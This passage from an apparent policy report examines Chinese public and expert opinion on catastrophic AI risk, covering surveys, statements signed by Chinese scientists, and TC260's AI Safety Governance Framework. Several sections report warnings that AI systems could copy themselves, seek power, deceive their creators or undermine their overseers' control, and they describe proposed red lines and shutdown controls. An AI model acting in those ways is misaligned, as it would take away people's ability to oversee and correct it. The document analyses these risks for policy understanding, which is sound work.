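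These polls mostly concern AI in general, and few of their questions come close to catastrophe. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a small study comparing China with Germany, has questions that do. The researchers recruited 60 people from China and 52 from Germany through their personal networks. Each person rated 15 out of 71 statements about what AI will do within ten years, judging how likely each was, how risky and how beneficial it would be for them if it happened, and how good or bad it was overall. The researchers converted the six-point answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

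The Chinese group gave lower average scores than the German group for risk (3.5 against 18.4) and higher ones for benefit (21.5 against 7.1). Its overall verdict was positive (19.7), while the German group's was negative (−11.9). But on the two statements closest to catastrophe, the groups differed in opposite directions. The Chinese respondents thought it less likely that people will no longer be able to control AI (−37 against 0), and they rated the risk of this far lower (7 against 70). They also thought it more likely that AI will destroy humanity (−19 against −54), and rated that as riskier (14 against −21). Because only about a dozen people in each country rated any one statement, Brauner and colleagues advise caution about individual statements. Their averages across all 71 statements are more reliable, but they include statements that have little to do with catastrophe, such as one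 about AI having a sense of humour.

### Why students and the public are poor stand-ins for researchers

Differences within one country can be as large as those between countries. In Pew's American survey, AI experts and the public were 39 points apart on whether AI will be good for the country, slightly more than the gap between the Chinese and American publics in KPMG's top row.

In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 9 percent of AI researchers worldwide thought the risks of AI were greater than the benefits. That is close to the Chinese public's 10 percent and far from the American public's 45 percent. If researchers in the United States answer like their colleagues elsewhere, the gap between the two countries could nearly disappear among researchers. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* contrasts the answers of more than 4,000 researchers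 with years of headlines about AI "doomers". Those headlines may partly explain why the public answers differently.

Students at Tsinghua and Peking University are closer to the research world, and some of them will join it. But Treehole is open to students of every subject, so most respondents may never have trained a model. Familiarity with AI may affect the answers, since Tsinghua's students, who reported knowing more about AI, were less likely than Peking University's to think it would surpass human intelligence. Yi Zeng's centre also surveyed students and scholars in AI-related fields, and 76 percent of them thought "strong AI" was achievable, while 50 percent of Corvino and Li's students expected AI to become more intelligent than people. But "strong AI" (强人工智能) includes human-level systems, so the comparison can't show which group has higher expectations. Neither result may reflect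 the views of the people who build China's models.

### What could distort the answers

With 1,028 respondents, chance should shift the students' figures by about three points at most. Larger gaps have to come from real differences in opinion, from comparing students with adults, or from how the survey worked.

Translation is the most obvious reason the answers may not be comparable. Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI", a phrase for AI that changes society as deeply as the industrial revolution did, so they used "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能). Many readers would take this to mean today's best chatbots, which probably made the questions sound less alarming and lowered the students' worry. A translator also has to choose between words for extinction. *Miejue* (灭绝) means a species dying out, while *huimie* (毁灭) means destruction and could also describe a ruined civilisation with survivors.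 The wider word should lead more people to call the outcome possible.

"Risk" is even harder to translate. *Fengxian* (风险) is the ordinary word for risks that a bank or regulator manages, and people can readily agree that a useful technology has some. *Weixian* (危险) means danger, and fewer people would probably say that AI is dangerous. The German answers suggest that "risk" is ambiguous even within one language. Asked to suppose that humanity was destroyed, respondents rated the personal risk below the midpoint, which makes sense only if many of them were judging how likely it was. Corvino and Li tried to word each question so that people would answer alike in either language, and Brauner and colleagues used native speakers as translators, but neither team reports testing whether this worked. A test could randomly give bilingual respondents the Chinese or the English version and compare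 the answers.

Online samples probably make China look more optimistic about AI than it is. KPMG's survey matched each country's adults by gender, age and region, but that doesn't guarantee the right mix of graduates and farmers. About two-thirds of its Chinese respondents reported some formal or informal training in AI or a related field, which is very unlikely to be true of Chinese adults as a whole. There is some evidence that this skews the results toward optimism. Brauner and colleagues cite a survey of 20 countries in which men, younger people and the better educated had more positive attitudes to AI. Corvino and Li found the same gender difference among students, with 83 percent of men and 76 percent of women expecting more good than harm. American online samples lean the same way, though probably less, so the bias would explain some of the gap between the countries but not all of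 it, and these figures don't show how much.

People in different countries may also use answer scales differently. If Chinese respondents avoid the ends of a scale, fewer of them will choose "very worried" or "very likely", and a comparison of extreme answers will make them look calmer than they are. In the German-Chinese comparison, the Chinese answers were slightly less spread out on all four ratings, which fits this habit but doesn't prove it. Avoiding extreme answers wouldn't turn a negative verdict into a positive one, so it can't explain why the two groups' overall verdicts had opposite signs.

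A habit of agreeing with any statement would instead inflate the 80 percent who agreed that AI will do more good than harm and the 85 percent who wanted regulation. It would also raise the share who called AI a threat to humanity, yet only 17 percent did. Since most students rejected the statement about safety without cooperation, the habit would mean that true support for cooperation is higher than 60.7 percent. Psychologists have long studied these habits, but neither Corvino and Li nor Brauner and colleagues tested for them. To do so, a survey team could have both groups first rate the same neutral example, such as a described traffic accident, and then adjust for any difference.

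Outsiders suspect political caution more often than any other error in Chinese surveys. It should push answers towards the government's position, which favours AI development, state regulation and international cooperation. KPMG's finding that 69 percent of Chinese respondents consider current safeguards sufficient is especially vulnerable to this error, because calling them insufficient comes close to criticising the government. Corvino and Li acknowledge that their questions on regulation and cooperation were political, and that students gave a WeChat ID to be paid, although the published answers are anonymous. They couldn't control for political caution.

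Their results, however, suggest that caution did not dominate the answers. Students most often chose surveillance and loss of privacy as the most worrying AI risk, with 27 percent of first-place votes, and a frightened respondent would be unlikely to pick that answer. Large majorities of American adults also favour regulation, without any comparable pressure. For catastrophic risk, it is unclear whether caution would raise or lower stated concern, since a respondent could read the official line as enthusiasm for the technology or as a call to keep it under control.

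Corvino and Li point to experiments on whether Chinese citizens conceal opposition to the Communist Party in surveys. Support for the Party is a much more sensitive subject than the future of AI, so a correction based on those experiments would not fit answers about AI. A list experiment on AI would be better. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements, the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, and everyone reports only how many they agree with. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without any respondent revealing their own opinion of it.

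### How large a gap could a survey detect?

Even a well-designed survey gives imprecise results if too few people answer it. In an invented example, a team surveys 40 randomly chosen AI researchers in China, and 6 of them, or 15 percent, see a high risk of losing control of AI. The usual margin of error for a share *p* among *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/40), or about 11 points either way, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 4 and 26 percent.

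If the team also surveys 40 Americans, both shares are uncertain, so the margin of error on the difference between them is wider than the margin on either. At least 14 Americans, or 35 percent, would have to see a high risk for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test. Thirteen would not be enough, even though the American share would then be more than twice the Chinese one. Surveying 1,000 Americans would reduce the smallest significant gap from 20 points to about 12. Surveying 10,000 would not reduce it much further, because almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 40 people surveyed in China.

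Those figures apply to a gap the team has already observed. Because samples vary by luck, a team needs to survey more people to have a good chance of finding a real gap. With 40 people in each country, it would have a four-in-five chance only if the true shares were about 15 and 42 percent, or further apart. To have the same chance of distinguishing 15 percent from 25, it would need roughly 250 people in each country, and to distinguish 15 from 20, roughly 900.

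O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed roughly 300 people in China and 940 in the United States, enough for a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 15 percent in one country and 22 percent in the other. Their Chinese respondents are not a representative sample, but they could publish the answers by country without a new survey.

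## Which risk statements have Chinese scientists signed?

Because no survey adequately samples AI researchers in China, signed statements are the best direct evidence of what particular Chinese scientists think about catastrophic risk. Between March 2023 and April 2026, scientists working in China signed at least ten public statements on the subject. These range from calls for attention to calls for a ban, so what a signature shows depends on the text.

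### The open letters of 2023

The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology. It called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. More than 31,000 people have signed it.

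Zeng Yi, who directs the AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the letter, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a 2026 memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* found further signatories in mainland China and Hong Kong, mostly people with little public profile in AI research. One of them, Chen Yongli, had founded a connected-devices start-up. Another, Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong, talked about his university's plan to ask students not to use the technology for a semester. A third, surnamed Zhang, wanted big companies to coordinate their work and did not agree with everything in the letter. Neither Ngan nor Zhang was talking about catastrophe.

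Chinese scientists had little to lose by signing the March 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which called on laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. No Chinese company had matched GPT-4 at the time, so a pause would have held back American laboratories first.

Zeng and three colleagues ran the Chinese poll that found 27 percent support for the letter's proposal, and published the full results in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023). Of the 566 respondents, a further 6 percent wanted to pause all large models, 31 percent opposed a pause, and 30 percent thought it would not work. One respondent called a pause "just a show". Among respondents who worked on large models, 46 percent opposed a pause, though 81 percent wanted mandatory ethics and safety rules for models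 that serve the public. Zeng had signed the letter, but about two-thirds of the people he surveyed did not support a pause. The poll was an online questionnaire, not a random sample.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. It consists of one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, counted three Chinese experts among the more than 370 signatories at launch:

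- Ya-Qin Zhang, dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research and a former president of the search company Baidu;
- Xianyuan Zhan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua;
- Zeng Yi.

The Center for AI Safety's list also includes Jianyi Zhang, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, and Alvin Wang Graylin, the China president of HTC, a Taiwanese electronics company.

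The one-sentence statement on extinction risk gives no probability or date and proposes no policy, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent or at 50 percent could both sign it. It is still the plainest statement about existential risk that any Chinese scientist has signed. Three of its 370 signatories were Chinese, less than 1 percent, although China produced about a quarter of the world's top AI researchers in 2022. The more likely reason is that the American nonprofit that organized the statement knew few people in China to ask, rather than that Chinese researchers were so much less worried.

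### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. These meetings of Chinese and Western scientists end in a joint statement in English and Chinese. Participants discuss the text for several days, so unlike the signatories of an open letter, they can object to its wording.

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. In the full text, published in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the signatories warn that "AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades" and that future systems may escape human control altogether. The Chinese version is firmer, using *jiang* (将), which normally means "will", where the English has "may". Four of the 19 signatories worked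 in China: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng and HongJiang Zhang, who chaired the research institute Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI).

The Ditchley text contains specific demands, unlike the extinction statement. Developers would have to register models above a certain ability, accept independent audits and spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety. Governments would need to be able to shut down a dangerous system and every copy of it. None of the 19 signatories headed a leading AI developer, so none of them would have had to fund the safety spending.

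The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, drew many more Chinese signatories and the first from Chinese AI companies. International Dialogues on AI Safety, the organisers' website, lists 24 signatories, of whom 13 worked in China:

- Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua;
- Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- HongJiang Zhang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan of BAAI, which co-hosted the meeting;
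- Yang Yaodong, an assistant professor at Peking University who runs a laboratory on alignment;
- Fu Ying, the former vice minister of foreign affairs;
- Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI;
- Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok;
- Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI company RealAI;
- Tian Suning, an investor who chairs China Broadband Capital Partners.

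The scientists called for a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators without human direction, and on systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify 'red lines' to prevent AI existential risks* quotes their reason, the possibility of "existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". By signing, Zhang Peng endorsed a ban on systems that his company might one day want to build. The next day the scientists met senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic about the statement, according to the organisers.

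Two months later, in May 2024, the journal *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues. Four of its 25 authors worked in China: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue, and Gao Qiqi, a scholar of politics and AI governance. The paper lists "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" among the risks and repeats the demand that developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety. Co-authoring a paper usually takes more work than signing a letter, and a co-author answers to colleagues for its argument. But the paper is only a few pages long, so it is unclear how much each of the 25 authors shaped it.

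The third IDAIS meeting was in Venice in September 2024. Its signatories argued that the global nature of the risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". Their main demand on companies, set out in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, was that developers must show their national authorities that a system will not cross red lines such as those from the Beijing meeting. Twelve signatories worked in China. The new names were Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist and a Tsinghua professor; He Tianxing, an assistant professor at Tsinghua; and Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The twelve include Ya-Qin Zhang, who took part in the meeting. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, marks him as a signatory, but the list on the dialogues' own site omits him.

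In Shanghai in July 2025 the claim changed from a forecast to an observation. The signatories wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked governments to require safety testing before and after release, and to agree on red lines that outsiders can verify. Fifteen of the 32 signatories worked in China. They included:

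- Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue and Fu Ying;
- Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the model developer StepFun, and Tian Tian of RealAI;
- Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research academy under the industry ministry;
- Gao Qiqi and Xudong Pan, both by then at Fudan University;
- Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI.

The other four came from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. Both institutions co-hosted the meeting.

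### Red lines, superintelligence and after

Charbel Raphaël's *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates* (2025) announced the next appeal on 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines", with strong enforcement. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng and Xue all signed. So did at least four Chinese AI organisations: BAAI, the Shanghai AI Research Institute, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (which Zeng heads) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* also lists Tang Jie, Huang Tiejun, Xianyuan Zhan, Brian Tse, and Liang Zheng of Tsinghua's institute for AI governance.

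The call is less demanding than its deadline suggests, because the organisers endorse no particular red line and leave the details to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Their examples range from AI control of nuclear weapons to chatbots that pass themselves off as people, and the text lists mass unemployment and disinformation among the dangers. A signatory could have any of these in mind, so signing is weaker evidence of concern about loss of control than signing the Beijing statement, whose ban names self-copying and power-seeking systems.

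The most radical demand that any prominent Chinese scientist has signed came a month later, in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. More than 700 people signed at launch on 22 October 2025, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, according to RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025). Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reports that Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were among them. The Future of Life Institute also lists an AI company executive named Peng Zhang, evidently Zhipu's chief executive. Someone who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away gives up little by supporting a conditional ban.

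The fifth IDAIS meeting, held in London in April 2026, was about misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed. The declaration warns that on current trends, criminals, terrorists and even lone individuals "will gain access to certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year". The signatories want a legal agreement, not just voluntary promises, under which governments and developers would test the most capable models before release and delay some releases. The full text is in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), whose title is about preventing AI-driven attacks from doing widespread harm to society. It mentions loss of control once, at the end, among the dangers that lie further ahead. The same founders had put that danger near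 the centre of the Ditchley statement two and a half years earlier. The change probably reflects how fast AI's hacking ability had grown, and it does not show that anyone had stopped worrying about control.

Chinese participation is unconfirmed for *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter about slowing AI development, and for a September 2026 paper by Hinton, Bengio and others on an intelligence explosion. Neither is evidence for or against concern among Chinese scientists, so the table omits both.

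### How much of the record rests on four people?

The table shows which of the ten texts list the four Chinese scientists whom English-language writers quote most. A blank for the pause letter, the superintelligence statement or London means only that the organisers and news reports cited above do not name the person.

| Text | Yao | Ya-Qin Zhang | Zeng | Xue | Others in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
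| Pause letter, March 2023 | | | yes | | Chen Yongli, Alfonso Ngan and others |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | | yes | yes | | Xianyuan Zhan; also Jianyi Zhang |
| IDAIS Ditchley, October 2023 | yes | yes | yes | | HongJiang Zhang |
| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 9, including Zhang Peng (Zhipu) and Li Hang (ByteDance) |
| *Science* paper, May 2024 | yes | yes | | yes | Gao Qiqi |
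| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 8, including Tang Jie (Zhipu) |
| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | yes | yes | | yes | 12, including Zhu Yibo (StepFun) |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | yes | yes | yes | yes | Tang Jie, Huang Tiejun, Xianyuan Zhan, Liang Zheng, Brian Tse |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | yes | yes | | | Zhang Peng |
| IDAIS London, April 2026 | yes | yes | | | |

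Ya-Qin Zhang signed nine of the ten statements and Yao signed eight. Without these four signatories, the Ditchley statement, the *Science* paper and the extinction statement at its launch would each have only one name from China. The Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements would still have between eight and twelve each.

The statements from the first four IDAIS meetings carry 44 signatures from 25 people who worked in China. Four of these people account for 14 of the signatures, or about a third, and 14 of the other 21 signed only once. Many of the 25 come from the same few institutions, with six holding posts at Tsinghua, three at BAAI and three at Shanghai AI Laboratory.

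The number of Chinese signatories grew from four at Ditchley to twelve in Venice and fifteen in Shanghai. Some of the growth is due to location, since people can more easily attend a meeting in their own city. But most of it came between Ditchley and Venice, which are both in Europe. Either more Chinese scientists had become willing to sign or the organisers had got to know more of them.

The same few people also represent China in other international documents on AI risk. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists fourteen steering committee members, five of them from China, including Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Yao and Zeng signed the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. Xue and Zeng spoke about existential risk at a meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders convened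 on Capitol Hill in April 2026 (Tsinghua University, 2026). MIRI's memo on China's willingness to cooperate cites Xue, Zeng and Yao. Most of these signs of Chinese concern come from the same four people, so they are not independent.

### Do heads of Chinese AI companies sign?

Some people at Chinese AI companies have signed risk statements, and those from Zhipu have signed more often than those from any other company. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing statement and seems to have signed the superintelligence statement. Its chief scientist signed the Venice statement and the red lines call, which the company itself also signed. The four IDAIS lists also include a co-founder of StepFun, the chief executive of RealAI and ByteDance's head of research. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot AI appears on any of these lists, nor does any serving Baidu executive.

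Zhipu's leaders may well be worried about AI risk, but the company's signatures haven't led it to take the precautions it promised. It was one of the three Chinese developers that promised a frontier safety policy in Seoul and had not published one by December 2025. That promise was more specific than anything in the red lines call, and Zhipu could have kept it on its own.

Zhipu may also have had a commercial reason to sign. Strict international limits on the most capable models would first restrict whichever company was ahead, usually an American laboratory at the time of these statements. Zhipu's leaders therefore had less to lose by signing than the head of a leading laboratory would have had, though this doesn't show that they were insincere.

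### What a signature shows

A signature is good evidence of a person's opinion if someone who disagreed would have been unlikely to sign. By that test, Ya-Qin Zhang's signatures are strong evidence that he thinks the danger is real. He signed nine texts in three years, probably more than a person would sign as a favour to a friend. The first was about extinction, and five came from meetings he helped to found. He has spent much of his career in the industry that these texts would restrict, and the superintelligence statement can't have pleased all his former colleagues.

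The published lists also suggest that taking part in a meeting did not automatically mean signing its statement. The organisers of the Shanghai meeting named Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a prominent participant, and his laboratory co-hosted the event, but he isn't on the list of signatories. He may have had no objection to the content, since the director of a large laboratory might avoid signing anything that outsiders could take for its official position. People who do sign usually do so only for themselves, so Yao's signature as a dean at Tsinghua does not mean that the university endorsed the statement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative states that affiliations on its biosecurity statement do not imply institutional endorsement, and contributors to the Singapore Consensus act in their individual capacities.

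Signatures are much weaker evidence of a profession's views than of the signatories' own, since a list can look the same whether few or many of their colleagues agree with it. Estimating how widely the profession agrees would require knowing how many people the organisers asked and how many refused, and organisers rarely publish either number.

The lists give some idea of how organisers and circumstances affected who signed. Two of the four Chinese signatories at Ditchley had convened the meeting. A third of the Chinese signatories in Shanghai came from the two Chinese institutions that hosted the meeting there. The red lines campaign invites only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", and its staff review each submission. People who know a host or already have a reputation are far more likely to be on these lists than an ordinary engineer with the same opinions.

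Ties abroad also help explain who signed. HongJiang Zhang is a foreign member of the US National Academy of Engineering, Zeng sat on a United Nations advisory body on AI, and Xue is dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua's international master's programme. Such people read the Western debate in English and meet its leading figures, which may be how they came to worry and is certainly part of how the organisers found them.

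Seniority affects who can sign safely. Singer and colleagues describe Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, and Fu Ying spent a career in diplomacy. Such people know which statements will cause trouble in Beijing, while a junior researcher has to guess. Most junior Chinese signatories at the dialogues had some kind of protection. He Tianxing works at the institute Yao heads, and several others work at Shanghai AI Laboratory.

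The Shanghai signatories also included two people from an academy under the industry ministry, who are unlikely to have signed something the ministry opposed. Their signatures suggest that the state tolerated the claim that AI systems already undermine human control. But that tolerance also made signing less risky for everyone else, so the other signatures are weaker evidence of what the signers privately believe. Fewer well-known Chinese scientists signed the pause letter, which called for a halt to development that ran against Chinese policy. Caution could explain this, but so could disagreement, because a scientist might sincerely want safety rules and still oppose a pause, as at least a quarter of the large-model researchers in Zeng's survey did.

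Counting signatories can understate concern as well as exaggerate it. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned of loss of control through recursive self-improvement at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. He is not on the signatory list from the IDAIS meeting held alongside the conference or from any earlier IDAIS meeting.

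### The same test for American signatories

American signatories are just as unrepresentative, though in a different way. Russell appears on these lists as consistently as Yao. He signed all of the first four IDAIS statements, the extinction statement, the red lines call and the superintelligence statement, and he co-wrote the *Science* paper. Other regular American signatories run the organisations behind the statements. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Max Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, which helped to start the dialogues. Two of the best-known "Western" signatories, Bengio and Hinton, are professors in Canada.

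These lists would mislead anyone who used them to measure American expert opinion. Surveys of the whole field show researchers almost evenly split over whether AI development should go faster or slower, and most signatories of the pause letter and the superintelligence statement want it to go slower. American readers know that prominent scientists such as Yann LeCun disagree, and they rarely assume that Russell's signature represents the views of American computer scientists in general. Yao's signature should be treated with the same caution as evidence of what Chinese computer scientists think.

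American company heads have the same mixed motives as Chinese ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the extinction statement while their companies were building the systems it concerned. Such a warning can be sincere and still help a company, because it implies that the company's product is powerful and may make governments more willing to listen to the company when they write rules. Neither man appears on the red lines campaign's list of prominent signatories, and neither company signed as an organisation, though Z.ai did. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals.

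Five people from Chinese AI companies signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements, compared with one from an American developer, Sam Bowman of Anthropic. The extinction statement shows the opposite pattern, with more signatories from American companies than from Chinese ones. Neither pattern shows on its own which country's companies are more worried, because the signatures mostly reflect who was invited to sign.

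People also sign statements without wanting what the public thinks those statements call for. Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. He said they did not want a pause but were worried about how the technology was advancing, and that the companies wanted the option to slow down later. The Chinese signatory who disagreed with parts of the 2023 pause letter was in a similar position.

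The two countries' lists of signatories differ most in junior staff. The red lines campaign's initial signatories include more than thirty employees of Google, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, not all of them based in the United States. Many are engineers and researchers without senior titles, and by signing they publicly called for limits on their employers. The only initial signatory from a Chinese AI company is Tang Jie, the founder of his company. Junior researchers in Chinese companies may be less worried than their American counterparts. It is at least as likely that the campaign, whose lead organisers work at a French centre for AI safety and a policy nonprofit, reached few of them, or that they had more to lose by signing.

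## What do Chinese official documents say about loss of control?

In September 2024 the Chinese state first described a scenario in which AI escapes human control, in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, writes the Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and has issued a new version every September since. The Framework contains what officials, state institutes, universities and companies could agree to publish, which may be more or less than any of them believes. But the three versions are similar enough to compare almost sentence by sentence. Ministries and Xi Jinping have since addressed the subject too.

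### 2024: the last item on the list

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) divides AI risks into those inherent in the technology (内生, *neisheng*, which China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) translates as "endemic") and those that come from applying it. Loss of control is the last item in the second group, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and the disruption of the "traditional social order". In one sentence, TC260 warns that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans".

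Most of that sentence would be familiar to a Western safety researcher. The exception is self-awareness, which an AI wouldn't need in order to have reasons to gather resources or resist shutdown. The wording also varies with the translation. In the English version, "there is a risk" of all this, while *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, words it more cautiously, saying such a development "could not be ruled out".

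To address the ethical risks in 1.0, TC260 recommends that developers filter training data to prevent discrimination and that AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and similar fields have emergency controls. Neither measure would do much about a system that copies itself to other computers. Elsewhere in the document, TC260 makes a more relevant proposal. It suggests registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass "a certain threshold", but doesn't say what the threshold should be. Chinese and Western scientists had asked for something similar at Ditchley Park a year before.

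TC260 treated misuse far more carefully than loss of control. It warned that AI could help non-experts design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It advised developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training and to improve their ability to trace what customers use their systems for.

### 2025: a sudden leap

Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025. According to CNA, TC260 wrote that AI could make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Version 1.0 had described the danger as a result of fast progress. A leap is worse for regulators because there may be no period in which the system is worrying but still weak. The scenario resembles an intelligence explosion, but TC260 did not say that AI systems doing AI research would cause the leap.

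Framework 2.0 also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", to the four that opened 1.0. According to a commentary that the CAC later published on its website, this principle is meant to guard against loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development, including a possible "AI breaking loose". This goes well beyond the wording of the principle. The commentary is by an expert, but the regulator chose to publish it.

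Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, drew a similar conclusion in another explainer. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes him as writing that 2.0 had brought "existential risks" into policy considerations. His two examples were the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. The first is a misuse risk, and humanity would survive most such attacks, even though they would be catastrophic, so Hong was using "existential" loosely.

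According to Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" as countermeasures for "extreme situations". A new appendix on trustworthy AI lists human control first and calls for a control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. These measures directly address loss of control, and version 1.0 had none that did.

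Sheehan and Singer list the exclusion of weapons data from training among 2.0's countermeasures, but the same wording was already in 1.0. The description of the threat did change. China Daily, a state newspaper, quotes 2.0 as warning that extremists or terrorists could exploit models' knowledge to acquire know-how and even make and use such weapons. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, mistakenly credits 1.0 with a third group of risks in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. These "derivative" risks are indirect effects on society and humanity. The text of 1.0 has only two groups, and China Daily reports that TC260 introduced the third in 2.0.

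In 2025 the Chinese standards committee TC260 wrote as though a one-click switch would be enough to control AI. The researchers in Severin Field's survey were divided on whether such a switch would work.

### 2026: warnings about behaviour already reported

TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the annual national cybersecurity week. The institutions that worked on it include the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre, according to the official release notice on Xinhua's website (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

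TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes its boldest claim in the preface, which states as fact that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势) in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It leaves open whether the speed and direction of this trend will go beyond what people can foresee and control, but says the question needs "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕).

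Researchers disagree about this, and only about a quarter of those in the Cybernews poll thought that AI systems already improve themselves recursively. "Has shown a trend" is a weaker claim than "already does", so the committee hasn't quite adopted the minority's position, though a cautious drafter could have claimed less.

In 2024, the opening paragraph of the principles included a promise to safeguard "national sovereignty, security and development interests". The matching paragraph of 3.0 omits this promise and adds a clause on actively studying common guidelines for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (灾难性风险). "Respect for national sovereignty" now appears in an appendix, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* ("China's chilling AI risk warning, and what should we…"), a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews.

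A smaller edit may matter more. In 1.0, TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals. The list in 3.0 has a fourth item, risks to human survival and development (人类生存发展). The CAC's commentator had used that phrase in 2025 to explain the Framework, and by 2026 at the latest it was in the Framework itself.

Still, both versions make the development of AI the priority. Version 3.0 calls it the "first task" (第一要务), and calls preventing risks the starting point and aim of governance. It also asks regulators to give companies room to make and correct mistakes, through "sandboxes" where new products run under supervision.

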